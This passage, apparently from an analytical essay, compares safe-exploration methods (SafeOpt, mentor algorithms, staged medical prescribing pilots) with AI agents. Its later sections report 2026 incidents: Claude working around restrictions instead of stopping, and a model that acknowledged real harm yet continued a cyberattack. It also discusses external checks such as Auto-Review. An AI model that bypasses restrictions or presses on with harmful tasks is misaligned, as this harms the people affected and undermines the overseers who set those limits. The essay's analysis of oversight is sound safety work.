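Much of the pilot's safety comes from its short list of treatments. The list leaves out isotretinoin, for example, an acne drug in capsule form that can cause severe birth defects. A cream can still irritate the skin or set off an allergic reaction, but the patient can usually stop using it. Keeping the task narrow gives the pilot both a reasonable seed and few treatments to choose from.

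The stages give the system more freedom as results accumulate, somewhat like SafeOpt's growing safe set. Unlike the safe set, the set of treatments stays the same, but more prescriptions reach patients before a doctor has seen the prescriptions.

The pilot also expands by a different rule. SafeOpt certifies a new point as safe only when a reading at another point is high enough to allow for the distance between them, whereas the pilot's stages, as reported, advance with the number of patients. SafeOpt also takes a reading in every trial, while the pilot takes fewer readings per patient as it goes on.

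The patient counts can support an upper limit on the average rate of mistakes. If doctors find no serious mistake in the first 100 prescriptions, the counting rule gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 percent. If they find none in the first 500, the limit is about 0.6 percent.

These limits also describe the average patient and could hide a problem in a small group. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether she is pregnant or has a certain allergy, allow 1,024 combinations, so the first 500 patients must cover fewer than half of them. If the company updates its model after patient 300, the earlier results describe a system it no longer uses.

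Weekly samples can be slow to reveal an error. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them contain the same serious mistake, and a doctor checks ten at random. She has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one of the two. On average she would take about ten weeks to find the problem, and by then about 20 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

The final stage is closer to the mentor algorithm of Plaut and colleagues than to SafeOpt. Their agent also asks for spot checks in a shrinking share of rounds, but a second rule sends every unfamiliar case to the mentor, even when spot checks are rare. Random spot checks cannot replace this rule, because they are no more likely to include a patient unlike any before her than any other patient. A pilot could add such a rule by sending every patient with an unusual history to a doctor first.

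### Do capable agents need fewer risky trials?

SafeOpt's only prior information about the machine is a seed and a kernel, whereas a language model has been trained on much of what people have written about accidents, side effects and computer failures. It can explain why wiping a hospital database would be a disaster without ever having done it. If it can already correctly predict the result of a dangerous trial, it does not need to run the trial.

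Information theory supports this argument. An agent that thinks a command is equally likely to work or fail gains one bit of information by trying it. An agent that is 99.9 percent sure of the outcome gains about 0.01 bits on average. If an agent tries a command only when the information is worth the risk, it will skip nearly all trials whose danger it can foresee. An algorithm that explores by picking actions at random can't distinguish these trials from informative ones.

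Prior knowledge could also help with most of the premises. A capable model can suggest safe first steps, name hazards that its designers forgot to list, and recognize when an extra space would make a routine deletion command catastrophic. It can also identify which facts about a situation are likely to matter, which leaves fewer dimensions to explore. It can often tell which actions are irreversible, although it can't make them reversible.

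This is a strong argument, and it explains why developers can let language models act without a million supervised trials. But even an agent that always uses what it knows will know least about new technology and the unusual details of a particular office or hospital, because people write mostly about hazards they have already met.

An agent that explores to get better at its goal also has no particular reason to find out whether the goal is correct. In CoinRun, the agent that had learned to run to the right could have used more exploration to find quicker routes to the wall, but it would have had no use for an experiment showing that it should have been collecting the coin.

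Exploration that an agent chooses is also harder to test. Suppose an agent follows a policy known to be safe but takes a random action in 1 step out of 100. If 1 random action in 1,000 does harm, exploration adds one harmful action per 100,000 steps. The agent would still eventually fall into any trap within reach, but an engineer can estimate the two rates separately. When a single learned policy decides both how to do the job and when to experiment, the engineer can't test those two parts separately.

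The 2026 incidents raise a more serious problem, which is that an agent can know about a hazard and go ahead anyway. Anthropic found that in most of the cases in its October report, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A restriction warns the agent about a hazard, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. In the cases that involved forms, stopping before submission would also have been a harmless default.

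Another Anthropic experiment tests more directly whether a model that recognises a risk will avoid it. Anthropic edited a transcript from one of the cybersecurity incidents to include stronger signs that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but continued the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the earlier incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

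Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that the models sometimes tried to stop the task. That is a fair point about the worst incidents, but it is less reassuring about the October cases, which, though milder, included tasks as ordinary as filling in web forms. Incident reports also leave out the cases where a model recognized a danger and held back, so they cannot show how often knowledge prevents harm.

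A language model may receive its safe set as an instruction, which it can understand perfectly and still not follow. SafeOpt does not have this problem, because the program that certifies settings as safe also picks the next trial, and it can pick only settings it has certified. The five premises therefore don't include a requirement that the agent stay within its safe set.

Developers can still use a model's knowledge of hazards if something other than the acting agent enforces the model's judgment. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to run a check called Auto-Review. The check looks for operations that may be dangerous and sends them back to the user. The acting agent's willingness to stop then matters less, but the check has to recognize the danger, and the user has to read the request before approving it.
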